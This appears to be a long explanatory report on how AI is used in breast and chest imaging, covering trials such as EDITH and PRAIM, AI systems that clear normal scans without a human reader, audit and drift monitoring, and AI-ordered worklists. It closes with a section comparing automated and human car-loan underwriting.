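The studies also left out different groups of women. ScreenTrustCAD excluded women with breast implants. In GEMINI, the AI couldn't read about 10% of the examinations it received, and a computer fault kept the images of nearly 5,000 other women from reaching it. De Vries and colleagues point out that the benefits would look smaller if averaged over everyone who attends screening.

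A fair comparison would test several arrangements in the same programme, with women assigned at random.

### The UK trial

A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will do this for two of the arrangements. The government's announcement, Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), gives a figure of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, while the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000. The trial launched in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

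Chance decides which of three arrangements a screening centre uses on each clinic day:

- Standard reading: two people read each mammogram without AI.
- AI in place of the second reader: one person reads the mammogram, and the AI then looks for cancers that this person may have missed.
- Triage: the AI assesses the mammogram first. One person reads it if the likelihood of cancer is low and two people read it if the likelihood is high, and they know the AI's result as they read.

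In EDITH, disagreements about recall go to arbitration by one or more people. In the triage group, cases with a very high AI score always go to arbitration. At least one person reads every mammogram, so EDITH, unlike AITIC, won't test letting AI clear mammograms without a human reader.

Each centre will use all three arrangements but only one AI product, which the researchers assign at random. Towards the end of the trial, they will run the other products on the stored images to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine. If the AI can't read a woman's mammogram, two people will read it, but the researchers will still count her in her original group. The results will therefore describe the whole screened population, including women like those GEMINI had to leave out.

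The researchers will compare each AI arrangement with standard reading. They are looking for at least 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women, a target based on MASAI, and will accept no more than 2 extra recalls per 1,000. This limit is strict compared with earlier results. Recalls rose by about 5 per 1,000 with the extra reader in GEMINI, 7 in AITIC and 10 in the German study. In the early MASAI results, the recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, which is right at the limit.

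EDITH will only partly separate the effect of routing from the effect of showing readers the AI's marks. In the group where AI replaces the second reader, the first reader does not see the AI's output, whereas readers in the triage group do. But the groups also differ in how many people read each mammogram, so either factor could cause a difference in their results.

According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), women can opt out, and participants won't know which group they are in. A joining centre may first run the AI briefly alongside two human readers so that staff can check the system and get used to its results. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

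Recruitment is due to run until November 2028. The first analysis will cover detected cancers and recalls. Interval cancer figures require a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, so they are unlikely to be complete before late 2031.

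## AI systems in use that clear normal cases without a human reader

In AITIC, two radiologists read every mammogram the AI cleared, so they could still catch cancers it missed. At least two companies hold European certificates for products that clear cases without this check. Before using one, a hospital or screening programme needs to know how many people with disease the AI would clear.

### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

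If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, even clearing women at random gives a negative predictive value of 99.4%. At a value of 99.9%, 1 in 1,000 cleared women has cancer, a sixth of the rate among all the women.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. In one of them, an Indian study of about a million X-rays, 99.9% of those the AI cleared were normal, but it also cleared a third of all the abnormal ones. The table compares that study with two others from the review and with PRAIM, a German breast-screening study that Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

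| Images | Normal among all images | Normal among images the AI cleared | Share of all images cleared | Share of diseased cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian chest X-rays | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 33% |
| Chest X-rays at visa centres in the United Arab Emirates | 98.5% | 99.9% | 71.5% | 3.8% |
| German mammograms (PRAIM) | 99.4% | 99.98% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Danish hospital chest X-rays | 28% | 92% | 8.5% | 0.9% |

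The AI in the Danish study cleared the smallest share of diseased cases, but the study has the lowest negative predictive value because most of the hospital patients had abnormal X-rays.

The last two columns are best read together, because an AI that clears very few cases will miss very few abnormal ones. If the Danish hospitals had cleared 8.5% of X-rays at random, they would have cleared about 8.5% of the abnormal ones, roughly nine times as many as the AI did. The same comparison for PRAIM gives a factor of 36. Vasilev and colleagues rated all three chest X-ray studies at high risk of bias, and they reconstructed the Indian and Emirati counts from published accuracy figures.

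A cracked rib and a lung tumour count equally in the share of diseased cases that the AI system clears, so the severity of the missed cases also matters, as does the number that human readers would have missed anyway.

### Vara's certificate for mammograms

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a European certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. If its software classifies a screening mammogram as clearly normal, it may report the examination as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining examinations. Vara describes the certificate as the world's first of its kind for breast imaging. The product is in Class IIb of the EU's device rules, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

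The certificate covers only organised population screening and excludes women with symptoms and diagnostic work (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). Cancer is much more common in those patients, so an AI that missed the same share of cancers would miss more of them per 1,000 women.

Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON, a monitoring system that runs around the AI model. ATMON sets the threshold at each site and tracks X-ray equipment changes, the state of the software, daily performance, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything.

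The announcement doesn't give the share of examinations that the AI will close or the share of cancers among them. Programmes across Europe can now buy the product, subject to national guidelines, but Vara doesn't expect them to adopt it immediately. It hopes the certificate will lead to larger studies and give guideline bodies something to assess.

### How PRAIM worked

Vara calls the PRAIM study an important part of the evidence for the certificate, but radiologists read every mammogram in that study. It ran from July 2021 to February 2023 at 12 German screening sites with 119 radiologists, who chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software or their usual software.

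Vara's software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It showed nothing at first for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist judged one of these to be normal, it displayed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it. This feature, called the safety net, is a form of second reading.

Eisemann and colleagues compared 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers had used the software with 201,079 women for whom neither had. They estimated that the software raised cancer detection from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no clear change in recalls. Safety-net alerts led to the detection of 204 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group.

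The study was not randomised, and the radiologists' choices distorted the comparison. Some used Vara's software to read the cases it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group, based on who read them and how the AI tagged them. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so the correction accounts for much of the measured gain. According to MedTech Dive, Vara funded the study. Stefan Bunk, Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer, co-wrote it.

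### What PRAIM implies about clearing cases

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower than in the comparison group. The gain in detection comes from the help radiologists had with the other examinations, as in AITIC.

A more direct test of clearing is what the radiologists achieved by reading the tagged cases. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged cases. At the measured average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would together spend about 170 hours on tagged cases for each cancer found. They also recalled 1,905 of these women, or 95 for each cancer, compared with 7 in the AI group as a whole. Some programmes might reasonably decide that these 20 cancers don't justify so much work and so many false alarms.

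But 20 may be too low. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the other group. Radiologists who saw the tag may have read less carefully. The two groups also differed in other ways, and with so few cancers the difference could be due to chance. If the tag did make them less careful, the comparison group gives the better estimate of what unaided readers would find, and the AI would clear 2.1% of detectable cancers rather than 1.2%.

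Neither figure includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for these over two to three years of follow-up.

### Normal chest X-rays

Autonomous reporting came to chest X-rays earlier. *The Verge Today's Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* covers the 2022 EU clearance of Oxipit's ChestLink, which issues a report by itself when it finds no abnormality on an X-ray. Like Vara's product, ChestLink is in Class IIb.

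In the Danish study in the table above, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* compares this with the radiologists' original reports, which mentioned far fewer of the abnormalities. The radiologists may have left some out deliberately because they saw no need to report old or trivial changes. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* suggests that the AI may be more useful for outpatients, whose X-rays are more often normal.

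In a second study, Plesner's team examined the severity of the errors by running an adapted commercial AI tool on 1,961 X-rays from four hospitals, of which 730 had no finding that mattered. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that the AI could correctly clear 24.5% to 52.7% of these 730, depending on the threshold, while catching at least 98% of the others. A radiologist then graded each error without knowing whether it came from the AI or a report. The AI had fewer critical errors than the reports, but its errors were more serious on average.

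Plesner's explanation is that radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI doesn't. He concludes that an AI that clears X-rays on its own has to be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the same standard of care.

The published examples show that the threshold can determine whether the AI clears an abnormal X-ray. One patient, whom the radiologist had sent for a CT scan, had a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The AI would have cleared the X-ray at the threshold for 98% sensitivity, but not at the threshold for 99%. The radiologist missed a faint rib fracture, and so did the AI at every threshold. The AI flagged enlarged lymph nodes that were missing from the radiologist's report.

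### The British silent trial

In a silent trial, the AI runs on new cases as they arrive but has no influence on care. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of Annalise CXR Enterprise at five NHS hospital sites. The software rated 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (about 20%) as normal.

The negative predictive value was 94%, which implies that about 750 of the cleared X-rays had a report classed as abnormal. Software had classified the reports by their wording, and its errors accounted for 412 of the disagreements with the AI system. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped other structures.

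Storey and colleagues give a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the AI has cleared, the relevant rate is 31 out of 12,422, or 0.25%. The experts reviewed only cases where the AI and the original report disagreed, so neither figure would include a lesion that both missed.

The AI correctly identified only 35% of the normal X-rays, so radiologists would still have to read four-fifths of all the X-rays. Storey and colleagues propose moving the cleared X-rays down the reporting queue rather than leaving them unread.

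Vasilev and colleagues are more optimistic and consider such systems ready for clinical use. They rely partly on their own study of 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow, where the AI cleared 55% and missed 290 abnormal cases. Their table gives no false alarms and counts 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although they put the usual share at 1% to 20%. They may have counted every X-ray that the AI didn't clear as abnormal. If so, the study shows little about how well the AI recognises normal X-rays.

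### Diabetic retinopathy screening

IDx-DR is the oldest autonomous system in medical imaging, according to Vara. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, so it decides both normal and abnormal cases.

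A very cautious threshold is harder to use with IDx-DR than with Vara's software, which can pass any doubtful mammogram to a radiologist. IDx-DR has no reader for doubtful photographs, so a stricter rule for clearing patients would send more healthy people to specialists. In the 2018 trial by Abràmoff and colleagues that supported its authorisation, IDx-DR detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

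An AI test that misses 13% of cases would be hard to defend where two doctors already read every image, but many people with diabetes don't have their eyes checked at all. In ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes published in 2024, everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way completed an examination within six months. With that difference in uptake, a test that detects 87% of cases will find more disease than referral, even if the specialists miss nothing.

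### Thresholds and exclusion rules

A threshold that works well for finding disease can work poorly for clearing people. In PRAIM, Vara used one model to tag cases as normal, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, and another for the safety net, tuned to raise few false alarms.

Hospitals sometimes have to adapt a tool designed only to find abnormalities. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, the software scored each X-ray from 0 to 100 for ten types of abnormality, and the researchers defined normality as 100 minus the highest score. An X-ray whose highest score was 12 would have a normality of 88. Rib fractures are not among the ten types, so a patient with a broken rib but clear lungs could get a high normality score. A stricter threshold wouldn't reliably prevent this error, so the hospital would have to exclude patients who have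 had an injury from automatic clearance.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give other reasons for excluding cases. After an operation, someone has to distinguish expected changes from those that need urgent treatment. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Nash and colleagues also propose letting the doctor who requested an X-ray ask for a radiologist's opinion on any cleared case. UK rules currently require a person to sign every report, so their proposals are for a future service.

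Researchers don't agree on what counts as normal. Some count an X-ray as normal only if it shows no changes at all, while others allow minor or long-standing ones. The looser definition lets the AI clear more X-rays, especially in older patients, so hospitals can't compare two products until they know which definition each uses.

### How many cleared cases to audit

When radiologists read every image, a hospital can compare their reports with the AI's results, but it loses this check once the AI clears cases alone. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, and that trainees could do some of this as practice in recognising normal images. They consider incident reports insufficient because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

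An audit of cleared cases needs a large sample when misses are rare. If an audit of n cases finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An audit of 1,000 cleared mammograms with no misses is compatible with 3 missed cancers per 1,000, half the cancer rate in the whole screened population.

The table shows the sample sizes needed at the miss rates in the British chest X-ray trial and in PRAIM. It assumes that the people who re-read the images recognise every miss.

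| | Chest X-rays | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among cleared cases | 1 in 400 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss | 1,200 | 17,400 |
| Sample for a 79% chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled | 3,600 | 52,400 |

In the last row, each sample would normally contain 9 misses, and the alarm goes off at 15. If the miss rate stayed the same, the alarm would still go off by chance about 4% of the time.

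A hospital group that clears 12,000 chest X-rays a year could audit 3,600 of them. But a screening programme that examines 100,000 women a year and clears 60,000 of them would have to re-read almost all the cleared mammograms, which would cancel most of the saving. The programme could sample more heavily from cases just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, but it would then learn less about cancers that the AI confidently rates as normal. Linking the cleared cases to a cancer registry covers all of them and catches cancers that an auditor would miss, but the results take years.

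A hospital can collect some of this evidence before its staff stop reading the cleared cases. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) describe software at two NHS trusts that applies the label "High Confidence Normal" to the GP-requested chest X-rays with the lowest abnormality scores. The trusts used it as decision support, so staff could compare the labels with radiologists' judgments without relying on the AI alone for any patient.

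### Monitoring for drift

An AI system's accuracy can change, or "drift", when a clinic buys new equipment, starts screening a different age group or updates the software. During the PRAIM study, Vara updated its software ten times and the underlying AI models three times.

At the London services where Kelly and colleagues tested Google's software, the AI flagged too many women until the researchers raised the threshold. If a clearing system's scores drifted too high in the same way, it would clear fewer cases and save less work. If its scores drifted down, it would clear more cases, including cancers, and radiologists would have less to do, so they might not notice a problem.

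Monitoring the cancer detection rate, as ATMON does, is a slow way to notice that the AI is clearing a larger share of cancers. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers. If the share of cancers that the AI cleared rose from 1.6% to 10%, the site would find about one cancer fewer each month, but the monthly count normally varies by three or four in either direction.

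The share of examinations cleared is a much faster signal. With 2,000 examinations a month and 57% of them cleared, chance would rarely move the monthly figure by more than 2 points, so a jump to 62% would stand out. The jump wouldn't show whether the additional cleared cases included any cancers, but it would give the site a reason to return them to radiologists while it investigated. A fault that affected only cancers, such as a failure to recognise one unusual type, would barely change the share cleared, and the site might learn of it only when women with missed cancers developed symptoms.

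## AI systems in use that set the order and number of human readings

When a hospital uses AI for triage instead of letting it close cases alone, an AI error can delay a reading or remove a second reader, but at least one person still looks at every image.

### Priority queues

Radiology departments often read scans in order of arrival, known as first in, first out. With an AI-triaged worklist, software checks each new scan and moves suspicious ones to the front. This helps the flagged patients only if there is a backlog, and it makes the other patients wait longer.

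In this invented example, a radiologist starts the day with 100 chest X-rays waiting and takes 2 minutes to read each one. Ten of them show an urgent problem. The AI flags 8 of those 10 and 12 of the other 90, and the flagged X-rays are spread evenly through the queue.

| X-rays | Number | Average wait in order of arrival | Average wait with flagged X-rays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99 minutes | 99 minutes |
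| Urgent, flagged | 8 | 99 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Not urgent, flagged | 12 | 99 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Urgent, not flagged | 2 | 99 minutes | 119 minutes |
| Not urgent, not flagged | 88 − 10 = 78 | 99 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new order doesn't change the total waiting time. On average, the radiologist reads the 20 flagged X-rays 80 minutes sooner and the other 80 X-rays 20 minutes later. The average wait for urgent cases falls from 99 minutes to 39, but the two urgent cases that the AI missed wait longer on average. If one of them was first in the original order, the radiologist now reads it after 40 minutes instead of immediately.

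If X-rays arrive one at a time and the radiologist is always free to read them, nobody waits and the flags make no difference. Most departments are somewhere in between. Suppose X-rays arrive at random and reading times vary randomly around 2 minutes (following an exponential distribution). The radiologist is busy for a share b of the time, including a share f spent on flagged X-rays. Queueing theory then gives these average waits in minutes:

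- Flagged X-rays: 2b / (1 − f)
- Other X-rays: 2b / ((1 − f)(1 − b))

If the AI flags a fifth of the X-rays and the radiologist is busy half the time, a flagged X-ray is read less than a minute sooner than it would be in order of arrival. If the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, it is read about 36 minutes sooner, and each unflagged X-ray waits 9 minutes longer. Flagging a larger share of the X-rays makes both groups wait longer.

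### Chest X-ray worklists in Singapore

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested an AI-ordered worklist at Changi General Hospital. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by the AI, most urgent first. This time they also had a tool that turned the AI's findings into an editable draft report.

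In the table, turnaround runs from the start of the radiologist's session to the finished report, and reporting time starts when the radiologist opens the X-ray. All times are medians in minutes.

| AI category | X-rays | Turnaround without and with AI | Reporting time without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 → 19 | 3 → 1.9 |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 → 53 | 2 → 0.9 |
| Nonurgent | 169 | 684 → 65 | 2 → 0.6 |
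| Normal | 415 | 672 → 64 | 2 → 0.2 |

Sridharan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the new order and the draft reports because they introduced both at once. But a new order alone can't shorten the wait in every category, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

Faster reporting explains part of the fall in average turnaround from 876 minutes to 82. Average reporting time fell by 77%, and a proportional fall in turnaround would have brought it down to only about 200 minutes. The two sessions probably differed in other ways. Each radiologist had about 132 X-rays, which at 2 minutes each is less than four and a half hours of work, yet the median turnaround without AI was more than 11 hours. Turnaround in the first session probably included time that radiologists spent on other work.

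The effect of the order is easier to see within the second session, where the median turnaround was 45 minutes shorter for critical X-rays than for normal ones. Urgent X-rays were only 11 minutes ahead of normal ones. They made up 42% of the total, so most of them still had to wait behind other urgent cases. The first session had no significant difference between categories.

The AI assigned the categories, so an urgent X-ray that it missed would appear in the table as normal or nonurgent, and the study can't show how long such cases waited. Radiologists also removed at least one AI finding from 47% of the X-rays, which suggests that some had moved up the queue by mistake. Sridharan and colleagues didn't test whether reports were as accurate with AI as without it, and they warn that normal cases may wait longer in departments with fewer radiologists.

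### Scans for pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs and can kill quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 CT scans that doctors in an American hospital system ordered because they suspected an embolism. The scans date from 2012 to 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The system's eight sites introduced AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, while other scans keep their place.

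The new order could rarely help, because for the median radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. The AI therefore worked mainly as a concurrent reader. Scans for a suspected embolism are already urgent, so radiologists may open them before the software finishes.

This may also explain why earlier studies disagree. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Schmuelling and colleagues, which found that a hospital reported suspected embolisms no faster nine months after it introduced AI. Sridharan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Topff and colleagues, which found that an AI worklist shortened the time to diagnosis. The 2023 study covered embolisms found by chance on scans ordered for other reasons, and those scans are more likely to wait in a queue.

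Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of cases where it detected a clot and 97% where it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. The table, which gives shares of all scans in the AI period, suggests a simpler explanation.

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
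| AI detects no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The two kinds of disagreement are about equally common. Their percentages differ because the AI detects a clot in only about one scan in ten, so a similar number of disagreements is a much larger share of the positive results than of the negative ones. The gap also appears in reverse, as the AI agrees with about 85% of the radiologists' positive reports and 98% of their negative ones. The gap is therefore weak evidence that radiologists treat the AI's positive and negative results differently.

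Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become too willing to follow it. The study has no independent check on who was right, so it's unclear which explanation is correct.

The published percentages imply that 26 patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's positive result. In 8 of them, the radiologist and the AI both reported a clot on the second scan. Some of these clots may have been present at the first scan, but others could have formed between the scans.

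### Single reading of low-risk mammograms in Denmark

In November 2021, the breast-screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region stopped having two radiologists read every mammogram. One radiologist now reads those the AI scores as low risk, and two read the rest using the AI's marks. If the single reader disagrees with the AI, radiologists settle the case by consensus, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested a similar arrangement.

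*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women screened in about the year before AI was introduced with women screened in the 11 months after. The cutoff for single reading was an AI score of 5 out of 10 at first and 7 from May 2022.

| Measure | Before AI (60,751 women) | With AI (58,246 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
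| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since previous screening | 845 days | 993 days |

The number of readings fell by 33.5% because about two-thirds of the mammograms were read once instead of twice. Cancer detection rose, but about half the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer. In an editorial covered in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald caution that finding more of these cancers may not reduce interval cancers.

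The fall in recalls may be partly a return to normal. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) gives a recall rate of 2.5% for the 2018–2020 screening round, almost the same as the rate with AI. The 3.09% in the table comes from a period just before the change, when the recall rate was unusually high.

The women in the AI group had also gone about five months longer since their previous screening, which gave cancers more time to grow. The longer gap probably doesn't explain the whole rise in detection. Among women screened after 2.33 to 2.66 years, Vejborg reports 9.6 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.4 without it. But most women in the AI group had waited longer than that, so the ones in this comparison may not be typical of the group.

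Vejborg, who heads the programme, reports that it had screened 53,438 low-risk women with one reader each by the end of 2022. Radiologists recalled 215 of them and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the previous mammogram, which radiologists could see but the AI couldn't. At one minute per reading, radiologists spent about 64 hours reading for each cancer found. Without a human reader, the programme would have missed all 14 at that screening, and nobody knows how many more a second reader would have found.

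A later study led by Lauritzen covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. Detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, which means that interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers. If all these figures describe the same women, there were about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 both before and after AI was introduced, and the sensitivity gain would come entirely from finding more cancers at screening. It is still reassuring that the interval cancer rate didn't rise when most mammograms went from two readers to one.

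### An extra expert reading in the United States

American practices usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they can use AI to add a reader rather than remove one. McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) studied such a workflow at five groups of community practices in *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*. They published the full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. The radiologist sees the AI's marks and suspicion ratings while reading. If the AI rates a mammogram as suspicious but the radiologist doesn't recall the woman, a breast-imaging expert reviews the mammogram.

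The study covers 577,742 mammograms read by 60 general radiologists and 35 specialists. It compares September 2021 to May 2022, when radiologists used older detection software, with August to December 2022, when they used the new workflow. General radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. The specialists' rate did not change significantly (4.47 before and 4.76 after).

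General radiologists therefore matched specialists who had the same AI. But the general radiologists' result includes cancers that the extra expert review caught, so it doesn't show that AI marks alone brought them to that level. The two groups may also have differed somewhat, since the specialists' odds of finding a cancer could have been anywhere from 18% lower to 11% higher than the general radiologists'.

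The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that the radiologists knew about the expert review, which may have affected how many women they recalled. The researchers also had no data on interval cancers. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which sells the workflow. DeepHealth's announcement, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), describes the higher detection rate as "associated with" the workflow, and the study's design cannot show that the workflow caused the increase.

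### Other changes during a rollout

A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate the effects of the AI from those of other changes over the same period. McCabe and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics and radiologists' experience, but no adjustment can cover every change in staff, equipment or patients.

In the embolism study, radiologists read an average of 5.3 embolism scans a month before the AI was introduced and 10.4 afterward. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest this increase may reflect higher productivity. But the number of scans per month had already tripled between 2013 and 2020, and fewer radiologists signed reports in the AI period (187, compared with 309 over the longer period before it). The share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75%.

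The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For patients with a clot, whom the new reading order should have helped most, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. These times include the wait for the scan, so busier scanners could have hidden a benefit from the AI.

In smaller studies, too, something other than the AI could explain the results. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) describes a Spanish hospital that introduced AI triage of emergency chest X-rays. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% of X-rays in late 2024 to 4.2% in late 2025. A milder season for chest infections or a new referral policy could also have caused the drop.

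Introducing AI at different sites at different times allows a better comparison, because sites with it can be compared with sites without it in the same month. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to make this comparison. However, their three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, all started in August or September 2019, so only the smaller sites can serve as a comparison after that. A hospital could get clearer evidence by switching the AI ordering on and off at random from day to day, much as the EDITH trial does with its reading arrangements.

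## Automated underwriting with referral to a human underwriter

Lenders underwrite applications much as insurers do. They decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate without knowing whether the borrower will repay, just as life insurers decide whom to cover without knowing how long an applicant will live.

### The referral band

When someone applies for a car loan through a straight-through system, the software checks that the application is complete and fetches the applicant's credit record. Fixed "knock-out" rules reject some applications immediately, and a model gives each of the rest a risk score. The system approves low-risk applicants, declines high-risk ones and refers those in between to an underwriter, who may ask for more documents. The software vendor dotData's *Automated Loan Decisioning* calls these groups the green, red and yellow queues, and puts the cost of underwriting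 a car loan at $40 to $70.

In this invented example, a lender earns $2,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on each default, so it breaks even if 25% of borrowers default. The underwriter rejects 40% of the applicants who would default, but also 1 in 15 of those who would repay. The table shows the lender's profit on 100 applicants at each level of risk, before paying for the underwriter's time.

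| Probability of default | Approve everyone | Decline everyone | Underwriter decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $160,000 | $0 | $159,300 |
| 25% | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 60% | −$280,000 | $0 | −$141,300 |

The underwriter is equally perceptive in all three rows but adds value only in the middle one. At 5%, there are too few defaults to catch, and at 60%, too many get past the underwriter. The example assumes that the underwriter doesn't know the score and judges every kind of application equally well.

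### Car loans decided by software or by people

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and fully automated underwriting at one of the ten largest car lenders in the US. The lender introduced underwriting software in 2013 and assigned each application at random to the software or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans.

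The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rates. The software put the risk factors into a regression equation, a much simpler method than today's AI, but its loans earned a profit of about 29.1% of the amount lent, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. Its borrowers had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower and paid 0.44 points more in interest.

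Some of the extra profit therefore came from higher prices. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, an older study of a car lender, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) estimated that credit scoring raised profits by about $1,000 per loan. Turning away risky borrowers and offering safer ones more generous loans contributed about equally to that increase.

Most of the loans in the experiment were due to run past the end of the study, so Jansen and colleagues used a model to estimate the final profit on these loans. Among the roughly 18,900 loans whose terms had ended, the software's lead was similar, at 2.5 points. These figures are profits per dollar lent. They don't show which method earned more in total, because higher interest rates can drive customers to other lenders.

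The next table gives the software's lead in profit, in percentage points, based on results that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021. It divides the loans into four equal groups by the borrower's credit score, and then by debt payments relative to income.

| Borrowers grouped by | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
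| Debt relative to income | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

People did not outperform the software in any of these groups. The published abstract reports that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, and that people's results worsened as loans became riskier and more complex. A lender that automated the easy applications and referred the difficult ones would have given its underwriters the loans that people handled worst.

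The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. Lenders bid against each other for a dealer's loans, and this lender imposed restrictions and higher rates on risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the loan could offer a better rate just below that limit. Just below the limit, the human underwriters lent to borrowers with lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies. The software's lead in profit on loans in that range was 7.5 points, almost three times its overall lead.

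A lender might reduce this problem by changing how it rewards underwriters or by removing the sharp limit. The tiers may also have limited how well underwriters could price loans, because everyone in a tier gets the same rate, while an equation can price each borrower separately.

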